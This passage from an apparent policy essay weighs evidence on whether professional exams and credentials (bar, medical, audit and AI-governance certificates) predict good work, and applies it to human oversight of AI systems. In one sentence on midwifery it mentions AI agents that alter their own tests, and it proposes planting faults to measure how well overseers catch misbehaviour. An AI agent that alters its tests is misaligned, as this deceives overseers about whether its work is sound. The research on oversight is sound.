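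Employers usually see the certificate and not the score, so the effect of being certified matters more to them than the effect of a score one standard deviation higher. Abulela and colleagues included board certification in their model and estimated that patients of certified doctors had about 13% lower odds of death. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise for that to prove certification is uninformative. A better test would compare doctors who barely passed with doctors who barely failed and kept working. The two groups would know nearly the same amount, so any difference in their patients' results would come from the credential and what it led to.

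The GMC was planning a national licensing exam, and Archer and colleagues reviewed for it the separate question of whether such exams improve care. They searched for research published from 2005 to early 2015 and kept 73 papers on licensing exams in countries comparable to Britain. Only 24 contained evidence about validity, and the rest were mostly opinion and description. Some of the 24 linked higher scores to better outcomes for patients or fewer complaints, but none showed that patients fared better after a country introduced an exam. No country had tried an exam with a control group, and the reviewers found no studies that compared care before and after.

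They point out that the evidence indicates that better doctors do better in exams, but doesn't indicate that exams improve doctors. An exam might still protect patients by keeping weak candidates out, but it can't keep out many if nearly everyone passes eventually. They also warn that public trust in an exam could draw attention away from other ways of regulating doctors.

The sixth premise requires only that people who score higher do better work, not that the exam improves anyone. Doctors who score higher probably do modestly better work. Multiple-choice tests of knowledge have predicted patient deaths and sanctions against doctors in two countries, and one test predicted deaths better than supervisors' judgement did. But every doctor in the American studies had finished medical school and had years of supervised practice before working independently. None of the studies includes anyone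 whose only preparation was to study for the test.

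## Whether exam scores predict how lawyers perform, and what carries over to AI

Lawyers are a better guide than doctors to how much an exam shows without supervised practice, because most American lawyers can take on clients alone after law school and the bar exam, with nothing like a doctor's residency. Research on lawyers also provides the strongest evidence against the sixth premise, that people who score higher do better work.

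### Ratings of new lawyers in Nevada

For *Putting the Bar to the Test* (2024), Scott, Goggin and colleagues wrote to 1,414 lawyers who had joined the Nevada bar after taking its exam between 2014 and February 2020. They offered a $10 gift card and some continuing education credit, and 524 lawyers (37%) took part. Participants could rate themselves on five skills, such as writing clearly and picking out the relevant facts of a case. Each participant also named two supervisors, two peers and a judge, and the researchers asked these people to rate the participant on 26 skills. The scales ran from 1 to 5 and came from Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck, Berkeley professors who had asked 9,555 law graduates to check the examples of behaviour that define each level.

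The researchers compared these ratings with the lawyer's score on her first attempt at the exam, adjusting for age, gender, race and the time since the exam. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for each standard deviation of score:

| Part of the exam | Self | Peers | Supervisors | Judges | Most variation explained in any group's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exam | 1% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 12% |
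| Multiple choice | 2% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| Practical tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Subject essays | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Ethics essay | 0% | −1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |

Scott and colleagues concluded that the exam doesn't meaningfully predict who will be an effective lawyer. A 2023 article in Nevada Lawyer, the state bar's magazine, said the profession had mistakenly relied on it.

Scores on the practical tasks were especially poor predictors, with no statistically significant effect for any group of raters. This is surprising because these tasks look the most like legal work. Candidates get a case file and some legal sources and write an analysis. The Bar Examiner places this at Miller's "shows how" level, above the multiple-choice questions. One likely reason for the poor result is that this part of the exam normally has only two tasks, compared with 200 multiple-choice questions,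 so luck with the topic affects a candidate's score far more.

The study is also harder to dismiss as the work of the exam's opponents because a defender of the exam helped design it. According to UC Law SF, a law school in San Francisco, the study began with an argument between its dean, David Faigman, and Rick Trachok, who chaired Nevada's board of bar examiners. Faigman had criticised California's pass mark in a newspaper, and Trachok defended the exam. They realised that neither had data and designed the study together. Trachok says he would not have given up the national multiple-choice exam without the study's results.

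Nevada will replace that exam in February 2027 with a test of basic law, 60 hours of supervised practice and its own performance test. The study gives this plan limited support. Both tests are new versions of kinds that predicted little about how lawyers perform, and the researchers recommended supervised practice but did not test it.

### How small an effect of 4% is

The percentages make the link look weaker than it was. Scott and colleagues divided the change in rating by five, the top of the scale, so 4% means 0.2 points. But nearly all ratings fell between 3 and 5, and the lawyers' self-ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.44 points. If judges' ratings had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, a 0.2-point difference would be a third of a standard deviation, which is modest but not negligible.

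A bar exam score that explains 12% of the variation in a lawyer's rating has a correlation of about 0.35 (√0.12) with that rating, and 10% corresponds to about 0.32. These are the highest figures for any group of raters. The Pennsylvania results implied a correlation of about 0.16 between a doctor's score and how her patients fared. The legal and medical correlations measure different things, so they don't show that the bar exam is the better predictor, but they make it hard to claim that exams work in medicine and fail in law. A fifth of a rating point sounds trivial next to three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, partly because nobody knows how much difference it makes to a client.

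### How good the ratings were

Several features of the study could have hidden a stronger link. Participants chose their own raters, and few people would name a supervisor who thinks badly of them. The raters also agreed with one another only modestly. If supervisors, peers and judges don't agree about who is a good lawyer, an exam can't agree closely with all of them. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability:

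0.40 × √0.40 ≈ 0.25

If scores correlated at 0.40 with lawyers' real effectiveness, and the ratings had a reliability of 0.40, the researchers would have found a correlation of about 0.25 between scores and ratings. Scores would have explained about 6% of the variation in ratings, even though they explained 16% of the variation in real effectiveness.

Everyone in the study had eventually passed, which also tends to weaken a correlation. The researchers reduced this problem by using first attempts, which 84 of the 524 lawyers had failed. About half of these 84 received ratings at or above the average, and Scott and colleagues take this as evidence that people who fail are no less effective. But supporting that conclusion requires the matching figure for those who passed first time. If a few very low ratings pull the average down, 60% or more of that group could be above it. In the researchers'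 model, supervisors rated lawyers who had passed first time 5% higher, or a quarter of a point, a statistically significant difference.

A supervisor may also know that a new lawyer once failed the exam and think less of her for it, which could have exaggerated the link. Replies from the 63% who didn't respond could have changed the result in either direction.

The study is good evidence against a strong link between bar scores and effectiveness, but not against a modest one. Nearly all the estimates were zero or above. Still, a law firm choosing between two new Nevada lawyers would learn little from their scores.

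### Lawyers who get into trouble

Other researchers have used professional discipline to measure performance, as the British researchers did with doctors. Kinsler's *Is Bar Exam Failure a Harbinger of Professional Discipline?* (2017) reports that the more attempts Tennessee lawyers needed to pass the bar exam, the more likely they were to face discipline, particularly early in their careers. Scott and colleagues report that the study covered 7,256 lawyers and that those who passed on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. According to Above the Law's *Failed The Bar Exam?* (2018), Kinsler reasons that poor study habits and weak academic skills cause people to fail the exam, and that lack of diligence and incompetence get lawyers into trouble.

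Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, collected the public records of 240,707 California lawyers. They had no individual bar exam scores, so they estimated each lawyer's score from the typical admission-test results at her law school. In their model, a lawyer who just reached California's pass mark at the time, 1440 out of 2,000, had an 8.8% chance of discipline over a 35-year career. A lawyer with the average score of people who pass first time had a 3.7% chance. Some law school deans wanted a pass mark as low as 1330, and a lawyer with that score had a 19% chance in the model.

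These estimates depend heavily on where people studied, because law schools were used to estimate exam scores. Graduates of less selective schools may be more likely to work alone, and lawyers in solo or small practices account for most discipline. In the model, that would look like an effect of exam scores. Anderson and Muller therefore also compared lawyers admitted in December, nearly all of whom had passed first time, with those admitted in June, many of whom had failed before. After allowing for the mixture in each group, they estimated that about 3.8% of first-time passers and 12.6% of repeaters had faced public discipline after 35 years. This comparison doesn't use law schools to estimate scores, though repeaters may also be more likely to practise alone.

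Anderson and Muller also report that California often makes lawyers retake the bar exam before they can return from discipline, and that only 37 of 360 such attempts succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many good lawyers would probably also fail an exam they took decades ago. Scott and colleagues describe a small study in which 16 lawyers with a "super lawyer" distinction took a practice version of the multiple-choice exam. None would have passed, and those who had practised longest got the fewest answers right, though none of the 16 had a reason to study or try hard.

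In *A Rebuttal to Kinsler's and to Anderson and Muller's Studies*, Patton (2019) argues that the data in those studies don't support the restrictions Kinsler, Anderson and Muller favour. According to Scott and colleagues' summary, one of Patton's objections is that discipline usually starts with a complaint, and some kinds of misconduct rarely lead to one. Prosecutors, for example, seldom face sanctions. A lawyer's disciplinary record therefore depends partly on who her clients are and whether they complain.

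Discipline also rarely concerns legal knowledge. *Examining the California Cut Score* (Winick, Quintanilla and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which only 4.14% of sanctions concerned competence, compared with 20% for failing to communicate with clients and about 18% for lack of diligence. This weakens the claim that the exam detects ignorant lawyers. Lack of diligence matters for AI oversight, though. Someone who doesn't read her client's letters might not read an AI agent's log either, and an exam that people pass by studying steadily could detect some of that lack of diligence.

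### Whether the bar exam itself protects clients

Winick and colleagues compared bar exam pass marks with the discipline of lawyers in up to 48 American jurisdictions from 2013 to 2018. Jurisdictions with higher pass marks had no fewer complaints, charges or sanctions. Public Citizen's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?* describes a later paper with the same finding, but that paper used the same kind of records for the same years, so it adds little new evidence.

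This appears to contradict Anderson and Muller, but the comparison could easily have missed an effect as large as theirs. By Winick and colleagues' figures, a pass mark of 1330 would have let 10,564 more people pass in California, in addition to the 65,006 who passed at 1440. The newcomers would have made up 14% of the total. Anderson and Muller's model gives a lawyer halfway between the two marks a 13% chance of discipline over 35 years, compared with about 5% for existing lawyers:

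0.86 × 5% + 0.14 × 13% ≈ 6.1%

So the lower mark would raise the share of lawyers who ever face discipline from 5% to about 6%. Scott and colleagues point out that discipline rates in some states are ten times those in others because states handle complaints differently. A difference of one percentage point would be hard to detect amid that variation. Most lawyers in the records had also passed their exams years earlier, sometimes under a different mark.

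Winick works at Monterey College of Law, which had campaigned for a lower pass mark, so he had an interest in the result. But he and his colleagues also show why a high pass mark needs good evidence. With a pass mark of 1440, 80.5% of white candidates eventually passed, compared with 53.1% of Black candidates.

*Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) used a better design. Until the 1980s, four states let graduates of a particular law school practise without taking the bar exam. Rozema compared graduates from before and after those states ended the privilege, using lawyers in neighbouring states as a control group. The share of lawyers with a public sanction was similar for the first ten years, but after 25 years it was 3.9% with the exam requirement and 5.1% without it (conclusion reprinted on TaxProf Blog).

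That is 12 fewer sanctioned lawyers per 1,000, but the exam may not be the only cause. Around the same time, these states also introduced an ethics exam or stopped admitting people with certain criminal convictions. The delay is odd if the exam works by keeping out people who don't know enough law, because they should make most of their mistakes early. Kinsler found the opposite pattern in Tennessee, and nobody has explained the difference.

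### Why medicine and law may differ

Lawyers' exam scores probably predict how well they perform, but only weakly, and the evidence is less convincing than it is for doctors. This is partly because a link is harder to detect for lawyers. Hospitals record every death, but good legal advice may leave no record, and a good lawyer can lose a hopeless case. Gray and colleagues also studied thousands of doctors, while the Nevada study covered 524 lawyers.

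Exam scores may also be less closely tied to performance in law than in medicine. The hospitalists in Gray's study all did much the same job, while the Nevada lawyers might have drafted contracts, defended people accused of crimes or handled divorces, and each would have used only a small part of what the exam covers. Lawyers also usually have time to look up the law, while a doctor with a collapsing patient has to recognise the problem in minutes. Knowledge affects the result more directly when there is little time to make up for not having it. Memory isn't the whole explanation, though, since doctors' higher scores on open-book exams also went with fewer deaths.

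### Five conditions for AI oversight

These differences suggest five conditions under which an exam score is more likely to predict good work, or under which researchers could at least find out whether it does:

| Condition | Hospital doctors | American lawyers | AI overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A settled body of knowledge | Largely | Largely, but each lawyer uses a small part | The statistics of testing, yes; models and rules, no |
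| Supervised training before the exam | Years of it before ABIM's exam | Often little | None for the AIGP; an audit or accounting credential for the AAIA |
| A measurable outcome | Deaths and readmissions | Ratings and discipline | Planted faults, but very little from ordinary work |
| Feedback on errors | Often within days | Often slow, though judges and opponents point out some errors | Rare for faults the overseer missed |
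| A similar job across workplaces | Yes, for hospitalists | No | No |

Because oversight has no measurable outcome, nobody can see from ordinary work whether exam scores predict how well people do it, though this doesn't make any link between scores and oversight weaker.

The lack of feedback is a bigger problem. A doctor who knows a lot about heart failure gets better at treating it partly because she sees which patients recover. An overseer who approves 1,000 logs and hears nothing back can't tell whether she missed any faults. She may know what automation bias is and never find out that she has it. Without feedback, a knowledgeable overseer has little chance to turn what she knows into skill, and may do no better than a colleague who scored lower. Employers could change this by planting faults and telling overseers afterwards which ones they missed.

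An exam score is better evidence of competence when the candidate has also done supervised practice, which favours the AAIA over the AIGP. AAIA candidates' jobs are probably also more alike than those of AIGP candidates. The AAIA might meet these conditions about as well for auditors of deployed AI systems as the bar exam does for lawyers. Neither the AAIA nor the AIGP does so for people who judge evaluations or watch for misaligned behaviour.

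AIGP scores could correlate more strongly with how well people oversee AI than medical licensing scores do with how well doctors perform, because AIGP candidates may differ more from one another. Medical schools and law schools select their students before any licensing exam does, so the people who take those exams are already fairly alike. Anyone can take the AIGP, and its candidates may include machine-learning engineers as well as people who have never seen a log. An exam can separate such different people more easily. But an employer can already tell an engineer from a novice by their CVs. She needs to know whether the exam helps her choose between two people with similar backgrounds, and the evidence from law gives little reason to think it does.

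### Accounting exams and auditors' careers

Accounting is a closer comparison than law, because auditors check other people's claims against records. But researchers have mostly linked auditors' exam scores to their careers rather than to the quality of their audits.

*CPA exam score and auditors' salaries*, by Ortín-Ángel, Sundgren and Millán, followed 643 Swedish auditors from three years before the exam for certified public accountants until two years after the results came out. Candidates need at least three years of practical experience to take it. Those who scored higher earned more afterwards, but not before. The researchers conclude that the score gives employers new information about an auditor's competence.

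The auditors' firms had watched them work for at least three years without paying the future high scorers more. The researchers think the firms couldn't tell who was good. But the firms may have been able to tell, and what the exam measures may have made little difference to the work. High scorers' pay would then have risen only because other employers could see their scores and bid for them. Because salaries reflect what employers believe about a score, they can't establish whether that belief is correct.

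In *Is professional exam performance associated with career success for Big 4 auditors?*, Fredriksson, Hay and colleagues (2025) studied 476 auditors in Finland who worked at the four largest accounting firms. Men with higher exam scores earned more, were more likely to become partners and had larger clients. For women the link was much weaker or absent, although they scored about as well as men. If pay and promotion only rewarded good audits, and scores predicted good audits, the link should hold for women too. Careers must also depend on other things, such as discrimination or who brings in clients, so career success is a poor measure of how well auditors do their work.

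Stricter entry rules have not clearly improved audits either. Ortín-Ángel and colleagues review research on the American rule that accountants need 150 semester hours of education instead of 120. Most of it found that the rule reduced the number of new accountants and did little for quality. However, this research concerns time in education, not exam scores. In survey data from 2006, certification with the CISA, ISACA's older audit credential, was associated with internal audit departments doing proportionally more IT audits, but this measures how much they audit, not how well.

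The auditing profession hasn't agreed on what a good audit is, which is part of the trouble. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) propose judging an audit by its accuracy, meaning how free the company's accounts are from material misstatement once the auditor has finished. The same idea suits AI oversight, since a good overseer leaves few serious faults in the work she approves.

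### A study that would settle the matter

A full version of the planted-fault study would recruit people when they register for the AIGP exam, so that it includes those who go on to fail. Participants would take the oversight test in the month before the exam and agree to let IAPP give their exam scores to an independent team. The team would pay them only after they had finished both, because otherwise the weakest candidates might drop out. In the oversight test, each person would judge evaluations, spot misaligned behaviour or audit deployments, whichever was closest to her own job.

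Over two days she would review 60 cases, 15 of them with a serious fault. She would know that some cases might be faulty, but not how many. Everyone would get the same amount of time and the same tools, including an AI assistant. Markers who didn't know her exam score would record the faults she caught, her false alarms and whether her reasons were sound. The team would also test about 100 experienced overseers who had never taken the exam. If they did no better than beginners, the cases would probably be a poor test, and the team would have to revise them before drawing any conclusion about the AIGP.

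Fifteen faulty cases give only a rough estimate of a person's hit rate, the share of faults they catch. For someone who catches about half, the estimate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 15)). If people's true hit rates also have a standard deviation of 13 points, the estimate has a reliability of about 0.5, and a true correlation of 0.30 between exam scores and hit rates would appear as about 0.21 (0.30 × √0.5).

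For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual level of significance, the team would need this many people:

n = (2.80 ÷ arctanh r)² + 3

With r = 0.21, that comes to about 175 people. Testing 200 in each job, or 600 in all, would leave some room for dropouts. With 200 people, an observed correlation of zero would rule out a true correlation much above 0.20 in that job. A correlation of 0.30 would be useful, because the top-scoring quarter of candidates would catch about 10 more of every 100 faults than the lowest-scoring quarter.

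The team should record each person's experience, technical education and current job, and give everyone a short test of general reasoning. It should report the correlation with and without adjusting for these. An employer who has only a candidate's score needs the unadjusted figure. The adjusted figure shows how much the score adds to what an employer can learn from a CV. Adjusting for reasoning would also show whether the exam measures anything specific to AI or mostly identifies people who are good at tests.

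None of this would show whether studying for the exam makes anyone a better overseer. To test that, the team could recruit 350 people who haven't started preparing and randomly assign half of them to study for 30 hours, the minimum IAPP recommends, before the oversight test. The other half would study afterwards. A study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations. If studying raised people's exam scores but didn't help them catch more faults, employers should discount a pass earned by cramming.

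The AAIA would need a smaller study, with about 200 candidates and only the cases about deployed systems. The researchers would have to record how long each candidate had worked as an auditor and whether they had audited IT systems before.

Paying 600 people $500 a day for two days would cost $600,000, about what 750 non-members pay in total to take the AIGP exam. Writing realistic cases would add a good deal to that, and the team would have to keep the cases secret so that nobody could train for them. The team should also publish its criterion for success in advance, such as a true correlation of at least 0.20 among people with similar experience.

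Participants would still know they were in a study, and people may look harder for faults when someone is watching. Some employers could agree to slip a few known faults into participants' ordinary work over the following six months, with safeguards to keep the faults from reaching customers. Each person would see too few faults to be graded individually, but the results across several hundred people would show whether those who did well in the study also catch faults in their ordinary work.

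## Whether relying on credentials improves oversight

Even if the planted-fault study showed that people with higher AIGP scores catch more faults, an employer would still need the seventh premise, that hiring or assigning people because they hold the credential gives it better checks on its AI systems than it would otherwise have. Once jobs and legal compliance depend on a certificate, people want it for reasons that have little to do with catching faults. Economists and sociologists have studied reliance on credentials in other occupations for more than fifty years, and many are sceptical of its benefits.

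### Credentials that ration jobs

In *Education and Jobs: The Great Training Robbery* (1970), the sociologist Ivar Berg compared the schooling that American employers demanded with how their employees performed. He argued that employers kept raising their requirements even though better-educated workers often did no better in the same job. One of his examples, air traffic control, is close to AI oversight because controllers watch for rare and dangerous errors. About half of the roughly 500 senior controllers in his data had no education beyond high school and had learned the work on the job. Because the data covered only people who had already risen to senior posts, it shows that a controller can do without college but doesn't establish that college makes no difference.

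Randall Collins, another sociologist, explained why requirements rise anyway. In *The Credential Society* (1979), he treats credentials as a currency that groups use to claim good jobs. As more people acquire a degree, it loses value, and employers ask for a higher one for the same job. In an earlier paper, Collins cited an estimate that only about 15% of the rise in American workers' schooling during the twentieth century came from a shift towards more skilled occupations. The rest came from more schooling within the same occupations. Some of those occupations had become harder, so credential inflation accounts for at most 85% of the rise.

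People who already hold a credential also have a reason to keep it scarce. Howarth (2020), in *The Professional Responsibility Case for Valid and Nondiscriminatory Bar Exams*, cites a survey about the pass mark for California's bar exam. Of the 34,295 lawyers who replied, 79.8% wanted to keep the existing mark, compared with 2.3% of 4,188 applicants. Both groups had an interest in the answer, and neither percentage is much evidence of which pass mark protects clients.

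Scarcity does more harm when nobody has to justify the test. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an American employer whose test screens out far more of one racial group than another must show that the test relates to the job. Howarth explains that courts have mostly exempted licensing exams because the examiners don't employ the people they test. In 1975 a federal appeals court upheld Georgia's bar exam, although all forty Black candidates who took it in July 1972 had failed and nobody had ever done a professional validation study. A body that sells a voluntary certificate is probably in a similar position. But an employer that requires the certificate for hiring isn't exempt, because the requirement is its own. If that requirement excluded one group disproportionately, the employer might need evidence that the certificate relates to the job, which IAPP and ISACA haven't published.

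The psychologist David McClelland criticized the tests themselves in *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (1973). One of his examples was Boston's exam for police officers, which asked applicants for the meaning of words such as "quell" and "lexicon". He thought the city should find out what police officers do and test people on that. He also argued that test scores seem to predict success partly because high scores help people get good jobs, so a link between scores and career success doesn't by itself show that a test measures competence. Barrett and Depinet (1991) reviewed the later evidence in *A Reconsideration of Testing for Competence Rather Than for Intelligence* and found that general ability tests predict job performance better than McClelland had thought. His point about access to jobs still applies to research such as the studies of auditors' pay.

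### How a useless exam can sort people

The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a credential can be informative even if its content has nothing to do with the job. His model's only assumption about the exam is that better workers find it easier to pass.

Imagine that half of the applicants for an oversight job are careful and half are careless. A careful overseer is worth $100,000 a year to an employer and a careless one $80,000. Employers can't tell them apart, so they offer everyone the average, $90,000. Then somebody introduces an exam on medieval history. Careful people study steadily and pass at a cost of $8,000 in fees, time and tedium. Careless people put it off, fail and try again, which costs them $25,000. If employers now pay $100,000 to those who pass and $80,000 to everyone else, the applicants face these choices:

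| | Cost of passing | Pay minus cost if she passes | Pay if she doesn't take the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful applicant | $8,000 | $92,000 | $80,000 |
| Careless applicant | $25,000 | $75,000 | $80,000 |

Careful applicants take the exam and careless ones don't, so employers were right to pay certificate holders more. The exam has separated the two groups perfectly but taught applicants nothing about AI. Each careful applicant has spent $8,000 and is only $2,000 better off than before the exam existed, while each careless one has lost $10,000.

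The model is partly good news for oversight, though economists often read it as a story about waste. If credentials help an employer put careless people in jobs where carelessness does little harm, its AI systems get better checks, and that benefit might far outweigh the effort of studying.

This sorting easily breaks down if passing becomes cheaper for careless applicants. Suppose a cramming course cuts their cost to $15,000. Some would then take the exam to earn the $100,000 salary, which would lower the average value of certificate holders and therefore their pay. Pay would settle at $95,000, where a careless applicant gains nothing by passing. By then, a third of careless applicants would hold the certificate, and only three-quarters of holders would be careful. If the cost fell below $10,000, every careless applicant would take the exam, everyone's pay would return to $90,000, and employers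 could no longer use a pass to tell careful applicants from careless ones.

The AIGP costs a non-member about $2,300 in fees and time if they study for 30 hours and their time is worth $50 an hour. Someone who needs three times as many hours spends about $5,300. A $10,000 raise would be worth it to both, so the cost of the exam would do little to separate them. The exam would separate candidates only if some can't pass however long they study, or never start. Cheating with a language model lowers the cost further, most of all for those who would otherwise have to study longest.

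### What licensing has done to quality

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman compared licensing with two looser forms of government control over an occupation. Registration only lists the people who do the work, while in his version of certification the government vouches for their skill. Friedman thought certification met most of the arguments for protecting consumers, because buyers could see who was certified and decide whether to pay extra. He thought licensing went further than consumer protection required and, in practice, let a profession limit competition.

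He recognised an exception for harm to third parties. Leaving the choice to the buyer protects people only if the buyer suffers the consequences of choosing badly. A homeowner who hires a cheap, uncertified decorator is the one who suffers from poor work, but a patient with an incompetent doctor may start an epidemic. AI oversight fits the exception rather well. For example, a bank chooses who reviews its loan system, and the applicants whom the system wrongly rejects have no say.

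Recent research on licensing mostly supports Friedman's suspicion. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than a million requests for home services, such as plumbing and painting, on an American online platform. A notice that the platform had verified someone's licence made little difference to whether customers hired them, while ratings and prices mattered a lot. In states with stricter rules for an occupation, customers had fewer professionals to choose from and paid more, but they were no more satisfied and no more likely to return. The obvious weakness of the study is that it relies on customers to judge quality. They can rate an electrician's manners and punctuality on the day, but bad wiring behind a wall may not show for years. AI oversight is mostly concerned with faults that are similarly hard to see.

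*The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* (Larsen, Ju and colleagues, 2020) studied changes in American states' rules for teachers between 1991 and 2007. Stricter requirements, especially for academic coursework, raised the bottom of the quality range among secondary school teachers, without noticeably hurting schools in poor districts. But the paper measured quality by how selective a teacher's college was, which is another credential. *What Does Certification Tell Us About Teacher Effectiveness?* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) instead used six years of pupils' test results in New York City. It found at most small differences between pupils of certified and uncertified teachers, and far larger differences among teachers with the same certification status.

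The best evidence on the other side comes from midwifery. Between 1900 and 1940, American states and cities began at different times to require licences for midwives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), D. Mark Anderson, Brown and colleagues compared the change in maternal deaths where licensing was introduced with the change in places that did not yet require it. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 6% to 7%. Early in the century, six to nine American women died for every 1,000 births, so the laws prevented roughly one death in every 2,000 births.

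These findings can all be true. Many midwives in 1900 had no training, and a few simple practices such as handwashing made birth much safer, so a licence that excluded or taught the worst of them could do a lot of good. An American electrician today has usually learned the trade whatever the local rules, so a stricter rule adds less. AI oversight resembles midwifery in 1900 in that many entrants are untrained and mistakes can cause serious harm, but it has far fewer simple practices known to work. Checking whether an agent has altered its tests may be one, but nobody has established a list of such practices and shown that following it prevents harm.

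### When the certificate replaces the check

Hiring a better overseer can worsen a company's oversight if the company then drops other checks. Suppose an uncertified reviewer catches 50% of faults and a second reviewer catches 40% of those that remain, so together they catch 70% (50% + 0.4 × 50%). The company replaces the first reviewer with a certified one who catches 60%, and drops the second review because it now has a qualified person. The share of faults missed rises from 30% to 40%.

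Credentials may also appeal most to less trustworthy firms. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) compared websites that carried a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices, with those that didn't. The sealed sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, by an independent measure of safety. TRUSTe checked applicants lightly, so the seal was most attractive to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. This evidence is about companies, not individuals, and an exam is at least harder to pass than a light check. But a firm with a weak review process still has more to gain from certifying its staff than a firm that can show customers its logs.

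The EU AI Act requires overseers to be competent but doesn't say how to prove it, which makes a certificate tempting as proof of compliance. A certificate is quick to file and to check, but neither the compliance officer nor the regulator learns from it whether the overseer opens the logs.

Credentials can also exclude the people who are best at the work. A machine-learning researcher who has found hidden faults in auditing games can't obtain the AAIA without first qualifying as an auditor or accountant, which usually takes years. She could take the AIGP exam, but passing would only show that she knows about governance. If a law or a large customer accepted only certified auditors, she might have to work under someone who holds the certificate but can't understand her findings.

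### New York's auditors

Since 2023, New York City has required audits of some employment tools without requiring auditors to have particular qualifications. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have a bias audit, defined as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) defines an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgment. The rule excludes people who helped to build or use the tool, or who have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but it does not require a degree, exam or experience. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) includes a comment from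 a member of the public saying that the city should regulate the auditors too.

The audit's main number is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. As a rule of thumb, American agencies suspect discrimination when the ratio is below four-fifths (0.8). Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't forbid any particular result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. It adds that different choices of test data could produce very different results. An unqualified auditor therefore has many opportunities to make mistakes.

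For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 by 11 auditors. Some were very poor. In 16% of the published reports, auditors used test data instead of records of real applicants, and at least one generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results reflected only that function. In other reports, the selection rate in a table didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections printed beside it.

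Missing data was a wider problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants the tool had assessed, and left them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.90. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150 and their ratio 0.60. If it advanced them all, the women's rate would be 95 out of 150, and the men's ratio would be 0.79 (0.50 ÷ 0.63). So even with a published ratio of 0.90, the true ratio for either sex could be below four-fifths.

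Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is an extreme case. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the rest, the share fell to 28%. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discriminatory hiring tools, but the team published its data and code, so anyone can check the figures.

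Employers and vendors treated the audits as reassurance. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" various standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

The city did not check the audits closely either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline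 to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and DCWP agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

### What qualified auditors would have changed

The audits can't settle whether New York should have required a credential, because there is no comparison city that did. But their faults suggest how much a requirement would have helped.

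An exam could screen out people who lack the basic grasp of statistics needed to see that random scores provide no information about a hiring tool. But these auditors may not have been ignorant of that. An auditor whose client had no usable records might have known the numbers were meaningless and still wanted to finish the job. Some of the auditors were also experienced, as three firms with a background in AI auditing or employment statistics produced 56% of the reports.

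Other faults came from the law, and a certified auditor would have worked under the same rules. The law allows auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data and to combine data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit containing little or no data about its own hiring. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

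The company under audit usually hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this problem with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where each factory chose and paid a state-approved auditor to measure its pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

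Changing who chose, paid and checked Gujarat's pollution auditors made them honest, which state approval had not done. A city that could make only one reform to its bias audits would probably gain more from assigning auditors to companies than from requiring them to pass an exam. But auditing an AI system is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so competence may matter more for AI audits than it did in Gujarat.

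### Britain's attempt to build a profession

The British government uses the term AI assurance for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy, and it counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market in 2024. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers three ways to assure the quality of these companies' work.

| What someone checks | Advantage | Difficulty |
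|---|---|---|
| The people, through professional certification or registration | Firms can show that their staff have the right skills | Needs training and an agreed scope, which don't exist yet |
| The process, such as a method for bias audits | Customers get more consistent services | Slow and costly, and could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist |
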